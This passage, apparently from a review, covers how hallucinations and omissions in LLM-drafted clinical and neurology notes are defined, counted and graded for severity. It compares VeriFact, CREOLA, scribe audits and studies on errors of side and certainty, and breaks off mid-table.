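Much of this drop comes from how the statements were selected. The subset includes only statements that at least one clinician marked not supported. This excludes every statement that all three marked supported, and those account for most of the agreement in the full dataset. When the clinicians split two to one on a statement, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that statement is always 33.3%.

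The selection does not remove statements that all three clinicians marked not supported, and these count as 100% agreement. If they had been common, the average would have been well above a third. Suppose *u* is the share of unanimous verdicts and *w* the share of statements on which all three clinicians differed. Then:

average agreement = u + (1 − u − w) / 3

At least one clinician chose "not supported" for 3,402 statements. These include all 478 three-way splits, so *w* is 0.14. An average between 31.4% and 34.0% then means that *u* is between 0.04 and 0.08, so all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about 4% to 8% of these statements.

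That result does not follow from the selection. Some clinicians may have missed the relevant passage, since patients had a median of 25 notes each, and some may have wanted more explicit evidence than others. If one reviewer marks a statement "not supported", that is a reason to recheck it, but does not establish an error.

### Why "not addressed" does not mean hallucination

"Not addressed" means only that the checker found no mention of what the statement describes in the material it searched. This shows that the statement is a hallucination only if the checker has everything the author had and searches all of it.

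The clinicians who wrote the summaries in MIMIC-III had much more information than VeriFact. The database contains intensive-care notes and reports of scans and heart tests, but no notes from ordinary wards or outpatient clinics. The clinicians had also spoken with patients and colleagues. VeriFact would mark a true statement based on a bedside conversation as "not addressed". That verdict is more reason to doubt a statement in an LLM-written summary, because the LLM had only the notes.

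A claim can also be judged unsupported because the search missed the relevant facts in the record. In the version of VeriFact that performed best on claims, agreement with the reference labels was 70.9% when the judge received five facts and 88.8% when it received 50. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most the team's hardware allowed. Evaluators should therefore search the full notes before calling a claim invented.

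Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, show that a failed search can improve a model's score. Their benchmark contains 18,000 tasks based on the records of 225 synthetic patients, with four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, insufficient evidence and conflicting evidence. A model that searches for the wrong kind of visit finds nothing and answers "insufficient evidence", which is sometimes correct by luck. The main experiment used 3,600 of the tasks. To count as fully correct, an answer needed the right verdict, the right records cited and, where necessary, a complete search. When the team told GPT-5.6 Luna how the database marks a completed visit, its rate of fully correct answers rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. But on questions where the evidence was insufficient, the share of correct verdicts fell from 49.2% to 29.3%, apparently because the instruction helped the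 model find records that it then misread.

The two negative verdicts are also hard to separate in practice. For the 77-year-old man, VeriFact marked a history of heart muscle disease "not supported", giving the reason that the retrieved facts did not mention the disease. By the team's definition, the verdict should have been "not addressed". VeriFact tended to make this mistake, and merging the two verdicts raised its best agreement on clinician-written claims from 64.9% to 79.2%. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks medical answers against guidelines, gives its judge a clearer distinction between claims that overstate a point in the source and claims that add one the source does not mention.

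Some developers go further and excuse certain unsupported claims. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) checks notes written from synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. It does not count routine wording about possible diagnoses or "pertinent negatives" (relevant findings that the note records as absent) as invention. This avoids penalizing harmless conventions, but it is risky in neurology. A note that says "no tongue biting" when nobody asked about it gives false evidence against a seizure.

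### What the record cannot catch

VeriFact checks only what a draft contains, so a one-sentence summary could score 100%. To find omissions, evaluators need a list of what the draft should include. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians choose the key facts for each patient, and a group of LLM judges checks whether the summary includes them. The group's verdicts agreed with the majority of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. The method would not detect a missing fact that the clinicians had also overlooked.

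Some systems use claim checking to correct a draft before anyone reads it. Fatehi and colleagues send the flagged sections back to the model that wrote them. Their checker passed 26.8% of a small model's first drafts and 75.2% after up to three rounds of correction. It passed only 32.4% of the dataset's own reference notes, mostly because it required more detail than they contained, so the pass rate is not a measure of clinical quality. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) first measures how much of the model's attention went to the source while it wrote each sentence, then checks the meaning separately, because a model can attend to a passage and still misstate it.

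An LLM judge's verdict can change with the order of the facts it receives. Chung and colleagues gave VeriFact the claim that taking the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone had led to a patient's altered mental state. A nurse had recorded the mix-up, but the physicians attributed the patient's condition mainly to infection. VeriFact returned "not supported" when the seven retrieved facts were sorted by relevance and "supported" when the same facts were sorted by time. Order made little difference to average agreement, but an evaluator who relies on single verdicts could run the judge several times with the facts rearranged. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) avoids the problem by checking values, times and logic with fixed rules, though these work less well in specialized fields that they do not yet cover.

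Checkers of this kind cannot correct errors in the record. VeriFact treats every note as true, even if it contains old errors that clinicians have copied forward. If an AI system wrote some of the notes, a later draft may repeat mistakes from those notes, and the checker will find support for them.

### AI-written notes as evidence for later notes

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens when language models read records that already contain AI-written text. They used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, which predates such models, so the original notes contained no AI text. The models wrote the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

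The first experiment concerned note bloat, the buildup of redundant text in a record. A language model summarized the earlier notes, and the team inserted enough of these summaries to make up 5% to 50% of the record. For comparison, the team inserted equal amounts of either text copied from clinicians' notes or boilerplate with no facts about the patient.

When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, the main model wrote about four more claims per summary than with copied notes. The share of claims supported by the clinician's summary was 3.7 percentage points lower, while the share that contradicted it barely changed. Most of the extra claims were therefore "not addressed" by the clinician's summary, and some may have been true details that the clinician considered unimportant. When AI summaries made up half of the record, an LLM judge also rated accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point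 scale than with copied snippets of notes. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest, at about half the normal variation between runs, but similarity to the clinician's summary fell for all seven models tested. Rewording the copied notes with AI had almost no effect, so the cause was the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

The second experiment tested for diagnostic overcall, meaning the recording of a possible diagnosis that the evidence does not support and that a clinician would have left out. The team chose a diagnosis absent from the record and had a language model add it to one passage as an open possibility. The control was the same passage, also reworded by AI, without the diagnosis. The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. Across five other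 models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When the models repeated the diagnosis, they nearly always presented it as a possibility rather than as confirmed. Overall quality scores did not detectably change.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the LLM judge on 22 of them about whether the diagnosis had carried over. But the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses overcalls and most of the others reasonable for the patient. Seven of the 14 overcalls carried over, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls carry over, because the team chose equal numbers of pairs with and without a carried-over diagnosis.

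The study's instructions for its claim checker state that "certainty is part of the claim", a rule that any evaluation of neurology notes could adopt. If the reference describes a seizure as possible and the draft states that the patient had one, the verdict is "contradicted". The same applies if the draft hedges a finding that the reference states outright. The instructions for splitting the text also require the model to keep words such as "possible" and "suspected", since the judge needs them to compare certainty.

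This rule would not catch an overcall if the model also copied its hedge. A checker that searches the whole record, like VeriFact, would find the inserted passage and could mark the claim supported. A checker that uses only the clinician's summary would mark it not addressed, as one claim among dozens. To find such errors, evaluators would need to know which notes an AI system had drafted, then trace the diagnosis back to where it first appeared.

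### An EEG report, claim by claim

Suppose a system drafts four sentences about the 34-year-old woman in the invented example, all of them correct:

- She has had two spells of lost awareness in three months and takes levetiracetam 500 mg twice daily.
- The posterior rhythm is 9.5 Hz and symmetric, and it reacts to eye opening.
- There are five sharp waves, all left anterior temporal and all in drowsiness or sleep.
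- The EEG is abnormal, and the sharp waves make focal seizures a more likely cause of the spells.

The table splits them into ten claims. The last column gives the verdict that a system like VeriFact should return if it has her earlier notes but not the recording or the clinician's EEG report.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Verdict from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| She has had two spells of lost awareness in three months | Notes | Supported |
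| She takes levetiracetam 500 mg twice daily | Notes | Supported |
| The posterior rhythm is 9.5 Hz | Signal | Not addressed |
| The posterior rhythm is symmetric | Signal | Not addressed |
| The posterior rhythm reacts to eye opening | Signal, with the time of eye opening | Not addressed |
| There are five sharp waves | Signal, read by experts | Not addressed |
| All the sharp waves are left anterior temporal | Signal | Not addressed |
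| All the sharp waves occur in drowsiness or sleep | Signal | Not addressed |
| The EEG is abnormal | Judgment based on the signal, her age and her alertness | Not addressed |
| The sharp waves make focal seizures a more likely cause of the spells | Judgment based on the signal and her history | Not addressed |

Only two of the ten claims are supported, although all ten are correct. An evaluator who counted "not addressed" as hallucination would report a hallucination rate of 80%. Six of the other eight claims need to be checked against the signal, as described earlier.

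Even claims that can be checked against the notes need care. Cuturrufo and colleagues point out that an order for a drug does not show that the patient received it. A prescription for levetiracetam is therefore stronger evidence of what the doctor ordered than of what the patient takes.

A claim without a date may also be checked against the wrong report. If the woman had an older EEG report with a rhythm of 8.5 Hz, a search for the posterior rhythm would retrieve it, and the judge might mark 9.5 Hz as not supported. The instructions for splitting notes in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) require a date on every claim, which would help prevent this. For claims about passing events in an EEG, the time within the recording would also be useful.

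If the draft had put the sharp waves on the right, one of its ten claims would be false, giving a score of 90% correct. An evaluator who checked whole sentences would find an error in one of four and score the same draft 75%. Because the score depends on how the text is divided, evaluators should list the false claims alongside it.

The last two claims are judgments that no single measurement can settle. A program can check whether the draft's description contains the sharp waves its impression relies on, but neurologists have to decide whether those waves justify the conclusion. Under the certainty rule, "The spells are focal seizures" would contradict a clinician's report that calls focal seizures only more likely, even if both mention the same sharp waves. A later diagnosis of epilepsy would not make the stronger wording right, because the EEG and the history available at the time did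 not establish that the spells were focal seizures.

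## Hallucinations, omissions and other errors: categories and severity

Sorting the errors in a list of false claims by type and potential harm makes the list more useful to a hospital. The main classification schemes come from general practice, emergency medicine and other fields outside neurology. They share terms but define them differently, so two papers that both report "hallucinations" may have counted different things.

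### CREOLA's categories

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) present CREOLA, a platform on which doctors check generated notes, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, changing the prompt or the sequence of steps from one to the next. In most experiments, GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of mock general-practice consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

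In CREOLA, a hallucination is anything in the note that the transcript does not support. There are four types:

- Fabrication: the note contains information that is absent from the transcript.
- Negation: the note denies a clinically relevant fact.
- Causality: the note gives a cause for a condition without explicit support in the transcript.
- Contextual: the note mixes topics that have nothing to do with each other.

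The doctors sorted omissions by whether they left out details of the current problem, the patient's background (past illnesses, medication, allergies, family and social history), or explanations and plans. They graded any error "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and "minor" otherwise.

The per-note figures in the table are calculated from the published totals.

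| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A single hallucination is more likely than a single omission to cause harm, as Asgari and colleagues conclude, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Overall, there were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The reported omission rate is only about twice the hallucination rate because omissions were measured as a percentage of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a percentage of note sentences. The average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note had 29.

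Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 negations, 33 contextual and 20 causal. More than a quarter of them came from Experiment 5, in which GPT-4 first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The 450 notes apparently include those from Experiment 17, which clinicians wrote. The 1.47% hallucination rate is therefore an average over good and bad configurations of a 2023 model, not the rate for any one system.

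### Where other schemes draw the line

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, sorted errors into three categories. An inaccuracy is a statement that is false or that the doctor's original note contradicts. A hallucination is invented information for which the original note contains no correct value. An omission is information the reviewer considered relevant but the summary left out. Two emergency-medicine residents reviewed summaries of 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department.

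| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

Both models date from 2023, so these rates are poor evidence about current systems. The hallucination rate is also partly due to the test notes, which had identifying details removed. Of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations, 15 were guesses at the missing words, which a system working inside a hospital would normally have access to.

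One GPT-4 summary reported a positive result on HINTS, a set of eye-movement tests for patients with vertigo, when the doctor had recorded a negative one. Williams and colleagues class this as an inaccuracy because the correct result is in the source. Under CREOLA, it would be a hallucination. It would be a fabrication under the definition in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which covers anything the source contradicts or lacks. If Williams and colleagues had used either broader definition, between 42% and 52% of GPT-4's summaries would have counted as containing a hallucination, depending on how many of the summaries with inaccuracies already contained one.

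Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes and sorted their errors into four classes: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. The last class covers correct statements that do not belong where they appear, and neither CREOLA nor the emergency-department scheme has an equivalent. Including it narrows the gap between the two products. Product A's notes had 66 errors and product B's had 61, but without this class the totals would be 62 and 46.

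The line between omissions and other errors can be unclear. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, describe a patient with a prawn allergy whose record stated that there were no known allergies. They classed this as a commission, meaning incorrect content, but another reviewer could reasonably call it an omission.

### Four hard cases

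Suppose a scribe drafts a note of a clinic visit by the 34-year-old woman in the invented example, with only the recorded conversation to work from. It might write any of these sentences:

- "She is right-handed." This is true, but nobody mentioned it.
- "Reflexes normal." Nobody tested them.
- "She has focal epilepsy." The neurologist called it possible.
- "Her brain scan was normal, so she can drive." The scan was normal, but nobody discussed driving, and a normal scan does not show that driving is safe after spells of lost awareness.

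In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) accept direct statements, paraphrases and reasonable clinical inferences as "supported", and count speculation and contradictions as hallucinated. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) use the same four classes as Biro and colleagues and divide them into finer categories. The table applies each scheme's published definitions to the invented sentences.

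| Sentence | CREOLA | Williams and colleagues | Biro and colleagues | Vachhani and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is right-handed | Fabrication | Hallucination | Addition, if the reviewer finds it inappropriate or irrelevant | Hallucinated | Addition (fabricated content) |
| Reflexes normal | Fabrication | Hallucination | Addition | Unclear | Addition (examination never performed) |
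| She has focal epilepsy | Fabrication is the nearest | Inaccuracy | Wrong output | Possibly supported | Wrong output (possibility written as definite) |
| Scan normal, so she can drive | Fabrication | Hallucination | Addition or wrong output | Hallucinated, unless the judge accepts the inference | Addition (fabricated content) |

Most of the schemes count "right-handed" as an error even though it is true. That is reasonable, because the scribe had no evidence for it. An evaluator can record it as unsupported and separately check whether it is true.

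Vachhani and colleagues give their LLM judge two rules that conflict when a note contains "Reflexes normal" but nobody mentioned testing reflexes. The judge should accept standard summary phrases, such as "in no acute distress" for a patient with normal vital signs, but it should reject any test that nobody mentioned. The second rule is safer for neurology, where a normal examination can be a reason not to investigate further. Fox and colleagues found a real case of findings recorded under an examination that did not take place. In a telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the scribe still described the rash under "physical examination".

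CREOLA has no category for lost uncertainty, so its totals don't measure how often a scribe turns "possible epilepsy" into "epilepsy". Vachhani and colleagues might accept this change, because they allow a diagnosis that the doctor never named if the symptoms suggest it, though their example of an acceptable inference keeps the word "likely". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the audit by Fox and colleagues, includes a stricter instruction that tells judges to flag a note that presupposes a diagnosis the doctor was still evaluating.

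None of the schemes has a category for a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct finding. An evaluator who splits the sentence about driving into separate claims will mark the normal scan "supported" and the permission to drive "not addressed", but won't record the faulty inference from one to the other. Zhu, Pan and colleagues report a similar case, in which GPT-5.1 ordered too low a level of nursing care for a critically ill patient. They called it a fabrication, although it was a poor decision rather than an invented fact. Evaluators who want to find reasoning errors would need to record them separately.

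### Likelihood and consequence

Three of the five schemes put "She is right-handed" and "she can drive" in the same category, although only the statement about driving could get someone killed if wrong. Each error therefore needs a separate severity grade as well as a category.

For major errors, Asgari and colleagues borrowed a method from the safety assessment of medical devices. They estimated how often an error occurs and how serious the result could be, then read the risk from a grid that combines the two. The likelihood is "very low" below 1%, "low" up to 10%, "medium" up to 60%, "high" up to 90% and "very high" above that. The consequences have five classes:

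| Consequence | What could happen to one patient |
|---|---|
| Minor | An injury or upset that soon passes |
| Significant | A minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Considerable | A severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
| Major | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity |
| Catastrophic | Only for death or permanent incapacity of several patients |

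The other outcomes also move up one class if they could affect several patients. "Major" describes both errors and consequences, so a major error, meaning one that could change the patient's care, could still have a minor consequence.

This method rates the likelihood of the error rather than of an injury, which also requires that the clinician misses the error and that somebody acts on it. Small samples are another weakness. Experiment 11 produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but a system that made one in 11% of its notes would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 25.

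In Williams and colleagues' study, an emergency physician scored each GPT-4 error only for its potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57 overall, 0.70 for inaccuracies, 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations. Inaccuracies were the rarest type, with only ten, so their higher average could easily be due to chance. The worst error, a hallucination, scored 6. GPT-4 filled in a removed diagnosis as vertigo probably caused by a stroke, but the patient had a migraine.

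One system can make fewer errors than another but a larger number of harmful ones. Suppose that in 100 notes one scribe invents the patient's handedness 20 times, while another wrongly clears three patients to drive. The first makes more errors, but a hospital should prefer it. The ranking of CREOLA's two best configurations also depends on whether major omissions are counted along with major hallucinations. Experiment 8 had one major hallucination and Experiment 11 had two, but Experiment 8 also had ten major omissions and Experiment 11 had none.

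Zhu, Pan and colleagues compared records written by physicians, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 256 patients with acute poisoning. The physicians had slightly more fabrications per record (0.28, compared with 0.24 and 0.26) but the fewest records with a potential for permanent harm or worse (two, compared with five and eight). The paper reports the difference in potentially harmful records as statistically significant (P = 0.02), but a chi-square test on the published counts gives P = 0.16, so the study is weak evidence that the models' records were more likely to cause such harm. The physicians did make clearly fewer errors in total.

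An error count is more informative when the errors are about equally serious. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays. The LLM's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.82, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. The average harm per error was nearly the same, so the extra errors meant more potential harm per summary.

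### From sentences to notes

Published error rates also differ in what they are a percentage of.

| Source | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentences wrongly left out | 3.45% |
| Menz and colleagues | Items of a medication history recorded wrongly | 2% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries with at least one hallucination | 42% |
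| Biro and colleagues | Notes with at least one error of any kind | 70% |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with at least one verified error of any kind | 31.3% |

A rate per sentence always looks better than a rate per note, because a note has many sentences. If *p* is the chance that a sentence contains a hallucination and *n* is the number of sentences, then:

share of notes with at least one hallucination = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

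At CREOLA's hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination, and a 12-sentence EEG report has a 16% chance, assuming hallucinations occur independently across sentences. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that 98.5% of its sentences are free of hallucinations even if more than a third of its 30-sentence notes contain one.

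The formula assumes that hallucinations occur independently in each sentence, but in practice they cluster within notes. Of CREOLA's 191 hallucinations, 54 were in 25 notes from Experiment 5. Even if the other 137 were each in a separate note, at most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) contained a hallucination. Applying the formula separately to Experiment 5 and to the rest gives about 31%. The true share would be lower still if errors also clustered within the other experiments. Evaluators who have the notes should count the affected ones instead.

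### An audit of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues counted errors by note. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. Of the 142, 57 were mock British general-practice visits, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40.

Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these 5,898 with the full transcript, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes).

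The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. One note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of ibuprofen. The next largest group was invented names and sexes, which should be less common when the scribe is connected to the patient's record. Excluding invented names, sexes and calendar dates lowers the share of affected notes from 31.3% to 24.8%. The 31.3% is also specific to this mix of consultation sources, because the share ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% between them.

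The 618 findings include repeats, because several searches could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors. If these had been scattered at random over the notes, about 37% of notes would have contained at least one, more than actually did, which is another sign that errors cluster.

Claude Opus 5 also graded 617 of the findings for severity and rated 476 (77%) critical, meaning that they could plausibly change clinical action or safety, compared with 44% of CREOLA's hallucinations and 17% of its omissions. The audit had discarded most of the less important candidates before grading, so the higher percentage does not necessarily mean that the scribes' errors were worse.

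### What the reviewer was told

The audit's most useful result concerns the instructions given to the model. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidates, a second time. This time they told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

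| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep what a reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

An evaluation of the same notes can therefore find that one in four is affected or that nearly all are. Changing the model while keeping the strict instruction doubled the share of affected notes, and changing the instruction more than tripled it.

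Two clinicians checked samples without knowing what the models had decided. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. This suggests that clinicians would count more errors than the audit did, although the 13 came from candidates the models had rated important and so do not represent all the rejections. The clinicians may also have been inclined to agree with anything presented as a possible error, since they accepted 45 of the 46 items.

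The definition of an error can change the rate just as much, and a vendor has an interest in a definition that lowers it. Vachhani and colleagues had an LLM judge check notes from 100 consultations and found that 35.2% of claims on average were hallucinated when the judge accepted only explicit statements. When it also accepted reasonable clinical inferences, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found. The looser definition may not account for the whole drop, because in the second check the judge could also consult medical reference material and facts from every section of the note.

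Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because they work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools and could benefit from their advice that buyers ask how a vendor measured its error rate. They used none of Composo's products in the audit and have published the prompts and verdicts. The physician who did most of the human checks also designed the study and wrote the severity scale. The comparison of instructions depends less on that physician's judgment than the other results do, because it used the same candidates and the same model throughout.

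These choices can greatly affect how many omissions a study reports. CREOLA's doctors found 3.8 per note, while the audit verified 0.25, although both used consultations from the same public collection of mock visits. The newer scribes may well omit less than GPT-4 did, but the audit's models also rejected 94% of the candidate omissions from its search, often because they classified the missing fact as unimportant or found it elsewhere in the note. The audit found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in a clinic pilot where physicians reviewed their own AI-drafted notes.

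## Errors of side, time, certainty and medication in neurology

The general error categories do not separate out the mistakes that can do the most harm in neurology. Other doctors use a neurologist's document to learn which side of the brain is affected, when things happened, how certain the diagnosis is and which drugs the patient takes now. One or two wrong words can change any of these, usually without making the sentence read worse. Few studies have counted such errors in real neurological documents, and most of those tested small or older models.

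### Four questions about 30 EEG reports

Pradeepkumar and colleagues inspected by hand 30 reports chosen at random from both hospitals. They checked whether each generated report correctly classified the recording as normal or abnormal, named the side of the head, described the frequencies and identified epileptiform activity. CELM classified recordings and named the side more accurately than the baselines, and it described frequencies well.

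One baseline received the signal power for each channel separately, so its input contained the differences between left and right. Its reports described the frequencies but did not place them correctly. CELM and the linear-layer baseline did better on side, and both use a pretrained EEG network that had already learned something about electrode positions. Correct measurements are evidently not enough if the language model cannot work out what they imply about location.

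Thirty reports are too few to estimate rates precisely. If a system classified 24 of 30 recordings correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%.

CELM's main failure, as noted earlier, was calling mildly abnormal recordings normal despite describing them correctly. One such draft mentioned "frequent bilateral but right-predominant temporal sharply contoured theta and delta slowing", which would normally make an EEG abnormal.

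Pradeepkumar and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of domain knowledge and suggest supplying the model with neurology guidelines. The model may instead have learned to end most reports with "normal" because many routine reports end that way. The developers could distinguish these explanations by giving the same language model only the written description and asking whether the EEG is abnormal. If it answered correctly, it would already have the knowledge, and guidelines would probably help less than training on more recordings with mild abnormalities.

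Hospitals could catch many of these errors without looking at the signal. A program could flag any draft that describes focal slowing or discharges but calls the EEG normal. A neurologist should make the correction, since the description may be wrong rather than the conclusion, and some slowing is normal in a drowsy patient.

### Why accuracy misleads when discharges are rare

All the models, including the baselines, did reasonably well on epileptiform activity. Pradeepkumar and colleagues caution that such activity is rare in their data, and elsewhere they list it among the findings CELM struggles with. Both can be true, because a system can score well on a rare finding by never reporting it.

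Suppose that 3 of 30 recordings contain discharges. The first system in the table writes "no epileptiform discharges" for every recording, and the second tries to find them.

| | Always writes "no discharges" | Looks for discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with discharges that it identifies | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Recordings without discharges that it wrongly reports as having them | 0 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
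| Accuracy | 27 of 30 (90%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78% |

The first system has the higher accuracy but is useless for finding epilepsy. Balanced accuracy reflects this difference but obscures how often the second system's positive reports are wrong. That system reports discharges in five recordings and is wrong about three of them. A doctor who acted on all five reports might treat three patients for a finding they do not have.

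With only three recordings that contain discharges, one more miss would lower the second system's detection rate from 67% to 33%. Enlarging the random sample would be inefficient, since at this prevalence 500 recordings would include only about 50 with discharges. CELM's test sets hold about 2,000 reports, so its developers could instead select 50 recordings with discharges and 50 without, and publish the detection and false-alarm rates separately.

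### The wrong side after a stroke

The best counts of side errors come from reports of mechanical thrombectomy, a stroke treatment in which a specialist passes a catheter into a blocked brain artery and removes the clot. Much like EEG reports, these have a detailed findings section and a short impression. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) trained the models on 1,900 German-language reports from the Charité hospital in Berlin, then had them write impressions for another 100 from the findings alone.

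A second-year radiology resident compared the summaries from the four best models with the findings and consulted an experienced neuroradiologist about discrepancies. The ranges in the table cover these four models.

| Content | Summaries that stated it | Completely correct when stated |
|---|---|---|
| Artery that the specialist reopened | 71–84% | 59–64% |
| Side of that artery | 54–64% | 70–79% |
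| Number of passes with the catheter | 38–56% | 41–76% |
| Complications and other important details (53 reports) | 25–38% | 31–50% |

For each model, 23% to 25% of summaries contained a hallucination. Of all hallucinations, 44.7% (51 cases) gave the wrong side and 30.7% (35 cases) gave the wrong artery. Most of these would count as contradictions here, because the findings gave a different side or artery.

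Eminovic and colleagues suspect that the models confuse sides because the reports repeat side and vessel names so often. The instructions, which defined every grade of a score for restored blood flow but did not mention the side, may also have contributed. The training impressions were sometimes incomplete, which could have trained the models to leave details out. Some summaries may have been right to give no side, since some vessels, such as the basilar artery, run along the midline.

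Omitted complications may be more dangerous than the hallucinations. The four models had a total of 212 opportunities to report an important detail, such as a complication, and did so completely correctly in only 29 (14%). In one printed example, none of the models mentioned a bleed that occurred during the procedure and stopped by itself, and the summaries stated that there were no complications. A doctor relying on such a summary could start a blood thinner without knowing about the bleed.

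Eminovic and colleagues warn that errors in an impression could lead to unnecessary imaging or an intervention at the wrong site. The thrombectomy is already over, so the risk is in later care. For example, surgeons sometimes operate on a narrowed neck artery after a stroke, and they need to know which side of the brain the stroke affected.

All seven models were small (at most nine billion parameters), and the researchers compressed them to save memory. Current large models would probably make fewer errors, so these rates should not be applied to them. The study is still good evidence that errors of side should be counted separately, especially since most of the models had nearly identical BERTScores (0.81 to 0.82).

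### The side of the symptom and the side of the lesion

Neurology has a further source of side errors, because each half of the brain mostly controls the opposite half of the body. A brain lesion that weakens the right arm is usually on the left side. The cerebellum is an exception, since damage there mainly affects the same side of the body. A system therefore has to track whether each "left" or "right" refers to the brain or the body.

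Wunsch and Hier (2026), in *Large language models for neurology*, review a test in which GPT-4 tried to locate the lesions from 46 published descriptions of acute strokes. Its F1 score was 0.85 for the brain region and 0.74 for the side, and it did worst on lesions of the cerebellum. Wunsch and Hier attribute most of the errors to incomplete descriptions or gaps in reasoning, not invented facts.

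A program that only searches for the words "left" and "right" will do badly on notes that give a side for both the symptom and the lesion. "Jerking of the right arm, with a left frontal focus" contains both words and is consistent. If a draft said "right frontal focus" instead, the two sides would match, but the location would probably be wrong. The checker has to extract the side of the symptom and the side of the lesion as separate claims, then compare each with the source.

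### Correct regions with invented reasons

The same mistake appears in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), a study of seizure descriptions. Doctors use these descriptions to work out where in the brain a seizure starts, which matters most when drugs fail, because surgery to remove that area may be the only cure. The researchers gave eight models 1,269 descriptions from the medical literature and asked them to estimate how likely each of seven brain regions was to be the source. The researchers knew the correct region because patients had become free of seizures after surgeons removed it.

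GPT-4 had an F1 of 52.3% without worked examples and Mixtral-8x7B had 51.7%, compared with 48.8% and 46.8% for two clinicians. Always naming the most common region would have scored 38.2%. The task was less like reading a clinic letter than you would expect from the paper's title, because about 70% of the descriptions had three words or fewer. The clinicians therefore also had much less information than they would have in practice.

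The two models' explanations differed far more than their scores did. A clinician rated 81 explanations from each model, and two raters checked the publications the models cited.

| | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
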